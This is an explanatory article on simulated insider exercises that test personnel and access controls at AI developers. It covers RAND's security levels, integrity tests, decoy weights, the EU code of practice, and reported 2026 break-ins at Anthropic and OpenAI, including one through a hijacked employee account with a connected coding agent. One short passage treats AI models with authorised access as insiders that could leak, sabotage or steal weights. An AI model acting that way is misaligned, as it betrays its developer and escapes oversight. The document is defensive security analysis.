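# Simulated insider exercises for testing personnel and access controls at AI developers

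## What is a simulated insider exercise?

A simulated insider exercise is an authorised test of what an employee or contractor could take from an organisation or damage inside it. Someone plays a harmful insider, or approaches staff as a spy or criminal would, and the organisation learns which of its controls work. Government agencies, banks, nuclear sites and airports run such tests. Companies that develop advanced AI also have reason to, because much of what they own is digital, valuable and used daily by their staff.

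In a hypothetical exercise, an AI developer gives a tester what a new researcher would get on the first morning: a laptop, a badge, accounts on the chat system and the code repository, and permission to run experiments on the company's models. The security team has placed a dummy copy of the model weights somewhere on the servers. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The dummy file has the right size and format but contains meaningless numbers. The tester has three weeks to find out whether they can get the file out of the company. A few people, known as trusted agents, know about the test and can stop it. A document called the rules of engagement specifies what the tester may touch and when the test must end.

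If the dummy gets out, the company learns which barrier was missing; otherwise, it learns what stopped the attempt and whether anyone noticed. The tester may not need to defeat any security controls. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that many ordinary workflows at AI developers give users full access to the weights, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model).

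### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. The person may be an employee, a contractor or a member of a supplier's staff. Official US definitions also combine access and harm, regardless of intent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force, whose definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". It also cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which counts a "special understanding" of the organisation as a form of access. This matters for a company whose secrets are partly ideas, because people keep their understanding after they leave.

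A malicious insider acts on a personal motive such as money, a grievance or a cause. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders start with legitimate credentials and familiarity with the systems, which makes it easier for them to corrupt training data and steal weights. They need not be senior. The same report mentions an allegation that an intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

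A recruited insider works for somebody else and may not know for whom. According to RAND, the recruiter can pretend to be anyone and can fit the story to the target. For example, the recruiter might talk about transparency to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or about a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. The recruiter may not offer any payment, or may present it as a fee for trying out a new product.

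Coercion uses threats of physical, legal or financial harm to an employee or to their family and friends. Recruiters can also create the grounds for a threat. They persuade an employee to copy one supposedly trivial file, then explain how serious that was and threaten to expose them unless they keep copying files.

A careless insider means no harm but sends a document to the wrong place or leaves a password where others can find it. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people like this.

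Finally, some insiders are hired under false pretences. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes states that seek access to US AI technology by recruiting insiders and through deceptive remote hiring. Applicants use stolen identities and AI-generated images, and some rely on laptop farms, rooms where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that a worker abroad appears to be in the country. RAND describes a slower variant, in which a state trains a candidate years before choosing which employer to target. Since many organisations filter applicants on similar criteria, one well-prepared candidate will suit several.

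These differences matter to a tester because defenders have a different chance to stop each kind of insider. A technical block stops both the careless employee and the thief. If an outsider tries to recruit an employee, that employee or a colleague can report the approach before anything is taken. The best chance to stop someone using a false identity is before their first day of work.

Some authors now count AI systems as insiders too. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a model with authorised access can leak, sabotage or steal much as a person can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists theft and sabotage by models among insider threats.

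### What an insider could take or damage

Model weights are the obvious target. Delaney and colleagues observe that developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, sometimes without the usual safety filters, so the internal model can be more dangerous than any model available to the public.

Weights are also the easiest of the assets to guard, mainly because of their size. A leading model takes up terabytes. Most people who work with a model need only its outputs, so a company can keep the weights on a small number of servers and let staff reach them only through an interface that resists copying. RAND's recommendations for the fourth of its five security levels (set out below) include a hardware cap on all data leaving the place where the weights are stored, at perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, the cap would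 be 100 gigabytes a year, and a thief who used the whole allowance would need twenty years to take a full copy. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

This arithmetic doesn't help with algorithmic insights, the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI models better, or cheaper to train and run. An insight might be a new way to clean training data, a method for improving a model after its main training, or a trick for running it at lower cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats these as a separate class of asset with its own security problem. The same insight exists in code, documents, slides, screens and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ones fit into a few sentences.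 The paper's example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, whereas stolen weights are a working model right away. But a thief with those resources can apply the insight to every later model.

In one case of alleged theft by eavesdropping, US authorities have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. Officials describe this in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, though the charge does not establish guilt.

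Code is harder to smuggle out than ideas but easier than weights. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many for anyone to memorize, but the files are tiny compared with the weights and sit on many developers' machines. An insider can also change code instead of copying it, and Delaney and colleagues list sabotage of a company's AI research as a principal harm, alongside theft of weights. They worry particularly about corrupted training data and evaluations, because the damage could pass from one generation of models to the next and be hard to detect.

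Unreleased plans can leak as ordinary documents that an employee had good reason to open. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and found no supporting evidence in its own review (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026).

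The choice of target largely determines what an exercise can show. The tester with the dummy weights will learn a lot about file permissions and network limits, but almost nothing about what researchers accidentally reveal in conversation at conferences.

### Three designs

The imagined case above follows the most common technical design, in which testers get employee-level access, meaning the accounts, devices, badge and information that an ordinary employee in a given role has. The testers usually belong to a red team, a group authorised to attack the organisation as a real adversary would. Security people call this an assumed-breach test because it grants entry and measures only what happens afterwards. It mainly tests technical barriers, such as whether a given role can read a particular folder or whether the interface to the weights prevents copying. RAND's recommended measures include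 a test of this kind by an outside team with employee credentials.

Monitoring software often works by comparing people with their own past behaviour, but a tester with a new account has none. Other exercises therefore ask existing employees to play the insider, with permission. A volunteer who has worked at the company for four years might spend two weeks gathering marked files as someone about to join a competitor would, without the monitoring team knowing about the exercise. This design is better for testing whether an alarm goes off, how long that takes, and how the person who sees it responds. However, because the volunteer risks neither a job nor prison, they may behave more boldly or carelessly than a real thief.

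In the remaining design, the employees do not know about the exercise. A stranger contacts them with an offer, or an apparent colleague asks for something improper, and the organisation records what they do. The exercise is an integrity test if it checks whether the employee goes along with it, and a reporting drill if it checks whether anyone tells the security team. Both test how people behave, which an inspection of permissions cannot show. Reporting deserves attention because there are often warning signs to report. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking protected information, in which other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

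In practice the designs overlap. If the tester with the new researcher's laptop asks the person at the next desk to share a password, a test of technical barriers becomes a test of an employee who never agreed to take part. The rules of engagement need to specify in advance whether testers may make such requests.

Several more familiar security measures resemble simulated insider exercises but test different things. In an outside penetration test, the testers start with no access and try to get in through the company's websites, email or front door. A good result shows that the outer defenses are sound, but it gives little assurance against someone who already works inside. In a discussion-only exercise, often called a tabletop, managers talk through a scenario, such as who should call whom if a researcher has resigned and the logs show large downloads. This is cheap and exposes confusion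 about who decides, but it cannot show that the logs would have recorded the downloads. A background check looks at a person's history, and RAND recommends that developers repeat an extensive screening every six months for staff with access to weights. Screening may keep out someone with a false identity or detect a sudden debt, but it doesn't test how a company's controls would work if an employee with a spotless record later turned against it.

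### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for deciding how strong an insider the tester should play comes from RAND's 2024 report and runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the protections of the levels below it. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

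| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
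| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with the resources of a state |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The threat model includes insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A developer that describes its security as SL2 has therefore made no claim about protection against its own staff, and a reader who takes the number as a general grade could easily miss this.

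RAND grouped disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates at SL3 because defending against either costs about the same, but it acknowledged that the necessary measures overlap only in part. Stopping a team of hired hackers is therefore weak evidence that a developer could stop a senior researcher with a grudge. Insiders remain a threat above SL3. Operations at SL4 also draw on specialists in human intelligence, so a realistic exercise at that level would give the insider some outside help. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

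A developer can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Such a company would be trying to stop an employee from copying the model, but would have no assurance that it could stop the same employee from explaining to a rival how to build one.

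## Which insider tests do security frameworks ask AI developers to run?

RAND advises developers that want to stop their own staff from stealing model weights to give an outside red team employee credentials and see how far it gets. For developers that also expect attacks by foreign intelligence services, RAND recommends adding integrity tests. Companies can ignore this advice. The European Union's code of practice puts more pressure on developers to protect themselves against insiders, and a 2026 proposal would have the US government fund red teams to attack AI companies, starting with those that volunteer.

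### RAND's tests, level by level

SL1 includes no test of staff. The security team looks for flaws in its own systems at least once a year, and new employees get basic security training.

Tests that involve employees begin at SL2. The security team sends employees phishing messages, which try to trick them into opening a harmful link or giving up a password, and tries other tactics an opportunistic attacker could use. RAND intends these drills to find and teach employees who don't follow security policy. An accredited outside firm must also attack the system before the developer can consider it secure. Both tests simulate an outside attacker, so an employee who recognises every phishing message could still steal the model weights.

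At SL3, where insiders enter the threat model, RAND calls for a much stronger outside team. Its members should have a record of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, often with experience at groups such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for unknown software flaws. The team gets enough money for complicated attacks, along with employee credentials and the system's design documents and code. It can generally also get any other access or information it requests, if that lets it test another part of the system. The team pays special attention to the interface through which staff use the weights and to the system that checks who is allowed in.

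An outside team needs this much help because a real insider could have spent years learning how the company works. At this level, RAND advises assuming that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they have studied the system for longer than its developers have. With limited time, the team can hardly catch up unless the company hands over the documents.

The phrase "employee credentials" doesn't specify whose credentials to use, and access varies widely among employees. Under the same SL3 recommendations, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. A tester with an ordinary researcher's account can check whether the interface limits output as intended, but can't find out what one of the 20 people with copying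 rights could do.

Under RAND's framework, an SL3 developer should have two independent layers of security, each of which it believes would hold even if the other failed completely. Reviewers, including the red team, test each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if either layer does. A tester who gets past the permissions on a folder but is stopped by the limit on outgoing data has still found a failure. SL4 requires four layers, and SL5 requires eight.

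SL3 also introduces reporting drills, though more tentatively. The company trains employees to recognise attempts to recruit or trick them and gives them clear guidelines for reporting anything suspicious. RAND would prefer this training to include staged attempts by the security team to see whether employees report them. SL3 also includes a programme through which anyone can easily report a security risk to the company's leaders, who must have it investigated. The drill depends on this programme, since an employee who doesn't know whom to tell will fail it however vigilant they are.

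Another SL3 measure is the decoy asset, a fake or marked file placed so that any access to it raises an alarm. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use. Most staff should not know which decoys exist or be able to look them up. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought decoys were ineffective. A company could test this with an insider exercise, in which the testers report whether they came across the decoy and the security team reports whether the alarm went off.

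### Integrity tests and attempts to empty the weight store

RAND's most intrusive test of staff is the "occasional employee integrity testing" it recommends at SL4. It does not specify what temptation to stage, how often to stage it or which employees to include. RAND says it is unclear how well the various approaches predict behaviour, but that at least some forms of testing have been shown to deter misconduct.

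A test can deter misconduct even if its individual results reveal little about the people tested. If employees know that any odd offer might come from the security team, some may turn down a real one. But a company deciding which researchers to trust with model weights needs a test that predicts behaviour, and RAND does not vouch for one. Later sections cover the evidence on particular kinds of integrity test.

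Two other SL4 tests do not test staff. In the automated version, the company places software inside the protected store that holds the weights, and the software continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In the manual version, people start from the server, look for creative ways to get information out, and close any route they find. Both are extreme assumed-breach tests, because the attacker begins next to the weights. They can show whether the store would withstand an attack by its most trusted administrator, but not whether a colleague would have noticed that administrator behaving strangely.

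By this stage, the outside red team must have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and it attacks the physical security of the weight store as well as the network. RAND also splits the insider-risk programme in two, with rules comparable to those the US government requires for classified data for anyone with access to internal resources, and a programme like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons, for those with direct access to the weights.

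SL5 adds no new staff tests, but all the earlier ones still apply. Its main change for insiders is a rule that nobody, however senior, may interact with the system alone.

### What supports RAND's list

These recommendations rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people: six government national security staff, six information security experts from industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It asked experts to rate how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, placed defences at the level where the relevant attacks became feasible, and revised the result over several rounds of consultation. It did not measure whether companies that run these tests lose less to insiders. RAND says the levels are not a complete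 standard or a compliance regime.

Only two of the 32 were insider specialists, so the list is probably more reliable about networks than about people. The ratings also suggest this, since experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but gave widely varying answers on recruitment, coercion and other methods that work through people. They did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it.

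The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they argued over details, such as whether to add or drop a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most controversial measures at these two levels were those likely to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and estimates of both the harm and the benefits varied greatly.

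RAND singles out disputes over how many people should have access to the weights and whether limits on outgoing data work well enough to justify their cost. It does not report how the experts divided over integrity testing, which could also harm workplace culture because employees learn that their employer may deceive them. A developer has a better case for starting with the SL3 test that uses employee credentials, because the experts disagreed less about SL3 and the test mainly inconveniences the security team.

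### What changes when the secret is an idea

The tests above all concern the theft of weights. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level includes the measures from the matching weight level, so a company at ISL3 should already be running the test with employee credentials, and one at ISL4 should be running integrity tests. The framework describes what each level of protection would probably require and leaves companies to decide whether they need it.

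An early requirement, added at ISL2, is a protected channel through which staff can report security concerns, including abuse by insiders, without fear of reprisal. Without this channel, a company's reporting drills may end up measuring how much employees fear reprisal.

At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add random spot checks on people with access to insights. Each check covers the employee's workspace, device use and handling of sensitive material, and the company tracks the results over time to adjust training and rules. The checks are meant to catch what monitoring software misses, such as a printed training recipe left on a desk. They are well suited to finding careless insiders, but a deliberate thief can keep such material out of sight.

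ISL4 includes a trap for leakers, in which the company creates slightly different versions of a sensitive document, for example by altering one setting in a training recipe, and watches for any of them to appear outside the company. The version that appears helps to identify the person, team or compartment that leaked it. This suits insights particularly well because an altered number can survive being retyped or read out over the phone, unlike a hidden mark in a file. The trap detects a leak only after it has happened, and an employee who trusts the altered number may waste an experiment on it.

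The other main test at ISL4 covers compartments, which are groups of secrets that each have their own list of authorised people. Independent assessors examine each compartment and try to get around its boundaries, for instance through a misconfigured permission or a routine task that moves files between compartments. The company tracks the weaknesses they find, and a later assessment checks that the fixes work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call for red-team exercises on each compartment. They accept that an employee planted by a foreign state is hard to detect, and they want the boundaries to confine such a person to one area of research. A company can therefore use the assessment to measure how much a spy could take, even if it doesn't know whether it employs one.

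Mandatory holidays and job rotation, also at ISL4, serve some of the same purpose without a staged exercise. Someone who takes over a privileged role for a few weeks may notice what the usual holder has been hiding.

The evidence is again expert opinion, but from a smaller group. Ten people attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, another ten contributed separately, and the researchers interviewed eight experts. Participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning spying that works through people, as the most serious threat, and they worried about employees revealing information in casual conversation or at conferences. Yet the tests added for insights mostly examine documents, devices and permissions. The closest to a test of conversation is the reporting drill carried over from the 2024 list, which checks whether employees report a suspicious stranger. It doesn't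 check whether a researcher who finds the stranger charming, and so sees nothing to report, says too much.

The experts in this group also disagreed about whether strong measures were worth the expense and disruption in particular organisations. Those who wanted the measures generally acknowledged these drawbacks, and those who stressed the disruption generally acknowledged that the threat was real.

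### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it has more force than a research report. Following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview, written in July 2025, gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled.

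The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. These companies commit to adequate security for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says the chapter covers insider risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the right measures depend on the "Security Goal" a company specifies, but include protection against insider threats.

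Companies that follow the code must therefore protect against insiders. They might do so through background checks, access limits, staged tests or a mixture, and ALLAI's summary doesn't specify which. The chapter's opening principles give some support to testing. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their measures against systemic risk are effective, and they accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. A company that had never tested its insider controls would struggle to argue that it was assessing them continuously. But this principle is too broad to determine whether the company should hire a red team or audit its logs.

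The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the code from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a little more specific. It lists encryption of unreleased weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them, and measures against insider threats. It exempts models less capable than a model whose weights are already openly available, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model's weights.

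### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. RAND noted in 2024 that such frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, often define their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. RAND created its own levels partly to try to provide such plans.

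*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives Anthropic credit for a programme to detect insider threats because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that its ASL-2 Security Standard includes an insider-risk programme. (ASL-2 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, unrelated to RAND's SL2.) Such a programme might include simulated exercises or might consist entirely of vetting and monitoring, so the credit doesn't show whether Anthropic has committed to any test.

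The same assessment credits Anthropic with internal and external red-teaming, but here the term means testing the company's AI systems for misuse and other risks, in some cases with help from biosecurity experts. A company can run many such tests without checking what its employees could steal.

### A proposal for government red teams

Both RAND scales deal with theft and don't cover sabotage by insiders. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) address attackers who secretly alter a model to make it perform worse or serve the attacker. They count insiders with direct access to training systems and data among the likely attackers, and they propose that the US government fund regular red-team exercises at leading AI companies.

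Banerjee and Aarne argue that such an attack usually has two parts. The attacker gets into the company's systems through hacking, stolen credentials or insider access, and then uses that position to corrupt the model. Few teams are expert at both, so they would have different teams test each part. Teams from US intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems. Specialised private firms would start with various levels of access and try to corrupt a model.

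The private firms would work on isolated computers with a replica of the training process, since an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing or damage the model irreversibly. Early rounds would give the firms every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences. Later rounds would gradually remove these advantages to find the weakest defence that still lets the company detect and block the attack. This design is attractive for insider testing because it could show how much access an employee needs before sabotage becomes possible. Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know whether a replica is realistic enough, and they are unsure how to test attacks on the earliest stage of training, whose effects later training might erase.

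The programme would grow in stages:

- A pilot would involve one or two major AI companies that volunteer.
- In the second year, two or three more volunteers would join.
- By the third year, participation could become mandatory for leading developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure.

The government would classify the results, so as not to publish a guide for attackers, and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies.

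Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent. In this classified exercise, which the US Department of Defense ran in 1997, a National Security Agency red team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. The defences proved inadequate, and Banerjee and Aarne credit the findings with prompting the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. The exercise is good support for the idea that embarrassing results can get a government to act. It is weaker support for insider testing, because its point was how much attackers could do with tools available to anyone, and a government programme could copy it faithfully without ever giving testers an employee's access.

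The table sets the frameworks side by side.

| Framework | What it asks for | Status and scope |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | Phishing and other opportunistic attacks on staff | Recommended; insiders are outside the threat model |
| RAND, SL3 | Outside red team with employee credentials, design documents and code; preferably also reporting drills | Recommended; covers theft of weights, not sabotage |
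| RAND, SL4 | Occasional integrity tests; automated and manual attempts to get data out of the weight store | Recommended; covers theft of weights, not sabotage |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL2 to ISL4 | Protected reporting, random spot checks, marked document variants, independent assessment of each compartment | Benchmark for companies that choose the level; covers theft of insights |
| EU code of practice | Protection against insider threats; continuous assessment of whether safeguards work | Commitment for companies that follow the optional code; most advanced models only |
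| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Insider-risk programme | Company policy |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Government-funded red teams that try to break in and corrupt models | Proposal; voluntary at first, possibly mandatory for some developers by the third year |

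## What is publicly known about insider testing at AI developers?

The public knows little about whether AI developers test themselves against insiders. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe efforts to guard against their own staff, and in autumn 2026 outside researchers reported getting into internal systems at each company. But those researchers started without an employee's access, and none of these disclosures gives the design and results of a simulated insider exercise. A developer may have run one privately, or described one deep in a system card or risk report, which are long safety documents about its models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the best-known disclosures whether such exercises happen, and have little basis for judging whether the companies' insider controls work.

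Several real incidents help show what a test should cover, including a theft that went unnoticed for more than a year and a case in which outsiders accessed a model through a contractor.

### What the companies disclose

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

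A company could check these physical barriers cheaply. An employee from another department, with an ordinary badge and the security team's permission, could try to reach the closed areas and record how often someone asked what they were doing there.

Anthropic has also described the threat to investors, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock market listing in November 2026. It said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Anthropic must have caught some false applicants, but it can't count the ones it missed. To estimate how many get through, it could ask authorised testers to apply for remote jobs under invented identities and see at what stage, if any, recruiters became suspicious.

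Anthropic has published more detail about some technical controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay about the models that developers use internally, cites two from the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic limits some computers to running approved programs and restricts how much data can leave its network. The second control resembles the cap on outgoing data that RAND recommends at SL4, but Anthropic enforces its cap in the network, while RAND recommends doing so in hardware. Both controls suit an assumed-breach test, because a tester can measure exactly how much of a dummy file got out.

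The essay's author thinks leading developers' security is roughly equivalent to SL3, the level at which RAND expects a system to stop insiders, but cites no test results for this. A developer that wanted credit for reaching SL3 could at least publish whether it had commissioned the test using employee credentials that RAND recommends at that level, who carried it out, and which roles the testers had.

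### Hiring for insider risk

Anthropic and OpenAI are recruiting more people to investigate insiders. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that Revelio Labs, a recruitment-data firm, counted 33 such openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025. OpenAI's count rose from 9 to 22. The article also gives an earlier count of 9 for Anthropic but dates it to both 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic's growth over two years is less certain than its growth over one.

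The job adverts describe investigators. OpenAI wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, who can run complex inquiries lasting months and look for threats before they cause an incident. The base salary is between $230,400 and $500,000. In early 2024 it advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. Anthropic's equivalent handles technical alerts, works out whether outsiders are targeting employees, and conducts what the advert calls sensitive interviews.

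These numbers show that the companies take the threat more seriously than they did, but a large team may still miss a thief if the right logs never reach it. A staged case would help test for this. A volunteer researcher could collect marked files and then pretend to resign, while the security team recorded how long the investigators took to notice, whether they could reconstruct what the volunteer had opened, and whether they knew when to involve the lawyers. Staff can lose their jobs after an investigation, as three safety researchers at OpenAI did after a leak inquiry in October 2026, and investigators' mistakes can harm innocent people. A new team therefore has good reason to practise on a volunteer first.

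### The 12-hour test of Anthropic

The most widely reported test of an AI developer in 2026 began outside the company, when Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for a way into Anthropic. The Washington Post broke the story on 26 October after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report, and *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarised the Post's account the same day.

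Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information, including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The work was part of a programme that pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. Nothing in Yildirim's description suggests that Anthropic gave Cathedral an employee account, a badge or a laptop.

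Anthropic disputes parts of this account. It said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software, so the 12 hours cover only the approach that worked. It confirmed that they had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records, but said they did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Both sides have reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic was weeks away from its stock market listing.

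If Anthropic's account is right, suppliers' software exposed business records, but the separation between those records and the company's code and weights held. The exposure still matters for insider risk because meeting transcripts can contain algorithmic insights, and pay and job-offer data could help a recruiter work out which researchers feel underpaid.

A company could have looked for the same weakness from the inside by giving a tester the account of a junior human resources employee, or of a supplier's support worker, and checking what they could read. Cathedral's result raises the question of why so much was readable once somebody got in, and such a test would examine that without a break-in. The argument over disclosure also supports having written rules of engagement. If an exercise had agreed targets and trusted agents following its progress, the company would know what the testers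 had touched without relying on their report.

### From a forum bug to OpenAI's code

In September 2026, researchers at another security start-up, Hacktron, reached OpenAI's main internal code repository in under 72 hours, starting from a bug in the company's public community forum. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how they used Anthropic's Claude models to help combine two critical vulnerabilities and take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the repository. The researchers submitted a single harmless proposed code change and stopped.

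The second half of this attack closely resembles an assumed-breach test. Once the researchers controlled an employee's account, they had roughly the access a dishonest employee would start with, and they could open the code repository without another break-in. They wrote that they could in theory have reached much more, including Slack and emails, because staff connect many services to Codex and ChatGPT. They didn't try this, and they didn't read the source code, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether an alarm would have stopped them.

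An insider exercise could start where Hacktron stopped. OpenAI could lend a tester an employee's account with the usual services connected, and let them continue until a control blocked them or the security team called. The tester should record separately what the account can read and what it can change. Plumb stresses this distinction for coding agents, but it matters equally for people, because an account that can read everything allows theft, while sabotage also requires someone to accept the change. Hacktron's harmless proposal showed that an intruder could suggest a change, but not that a harmful one would pass review.

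### OpenAI's security sprint with Cathedral

On 2 November 2026, one week after the reports about Anthropic, OpenAI said it was planning its next "internal security sprint", in which Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models alongside the company's own teams to challenge its defences. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part in the previous sprint, which focused on finding and fixing weaknesses. As of 3 November, OpenAI had not given a start date for the next one.

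The work described in the announcement could equally be an assumed-breach test or an attack from outside with some help from staff. Which it is depends on details such as which accounts Cathedral receives, whether the monitoring team knows about the work, and whether the targets include research documents and weights. Working alongside the defenders is a good way to find and fix many flaws quickly, but it is a poor test of whether anyone would notice a stealthy theft, because the people who should notice are helping with the search.

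OpenAI made two other changes at about the same time. It raised its top reward for outsiders who report exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026). On 6 November it announced that Hacktron would examine the connections between its systems and other companies' services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). Hacktron's testing is a sensible response to the break-ins, both of which depended on connected services or suppliers' software. Rewards for flaws do less about insiders, because insiders often don't need a flaw and an outside bounty hunter couldn't find out that a role gives staff access to too many files.

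### Code that engineers on any project could read

The repository that Hacktron reached had worried some OpenAI employees for years. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The report, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), describes a single repository that held most of the company's code, and anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

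OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or their weights. One of Reuters' five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models. According to EconoTimes, the company said it now reviews internal tools regularly.

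Both accounts can be true, since the complaints go back to 2022 while the reply describes the present, and the two concern different assets. A repository without weights can still contain years of algorithmic insights, and chat messages can reveal such insights too. According to Huxiu, a hacker got into an internal forum for OpenAI employees in early 2023 and took details about the design of the company's technology from their posts, but did not get into the systems where it trained and stored its models.

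If Reuters' sources are right, the control that failed here was the limit on what each role may read. The repository was large, dense and complicated enough to put off some would-be thieves, which may once have made up for this failure, but AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now sift through that much material. An access test from 2022 may therefore badly underestimate what the same permissions expose today.

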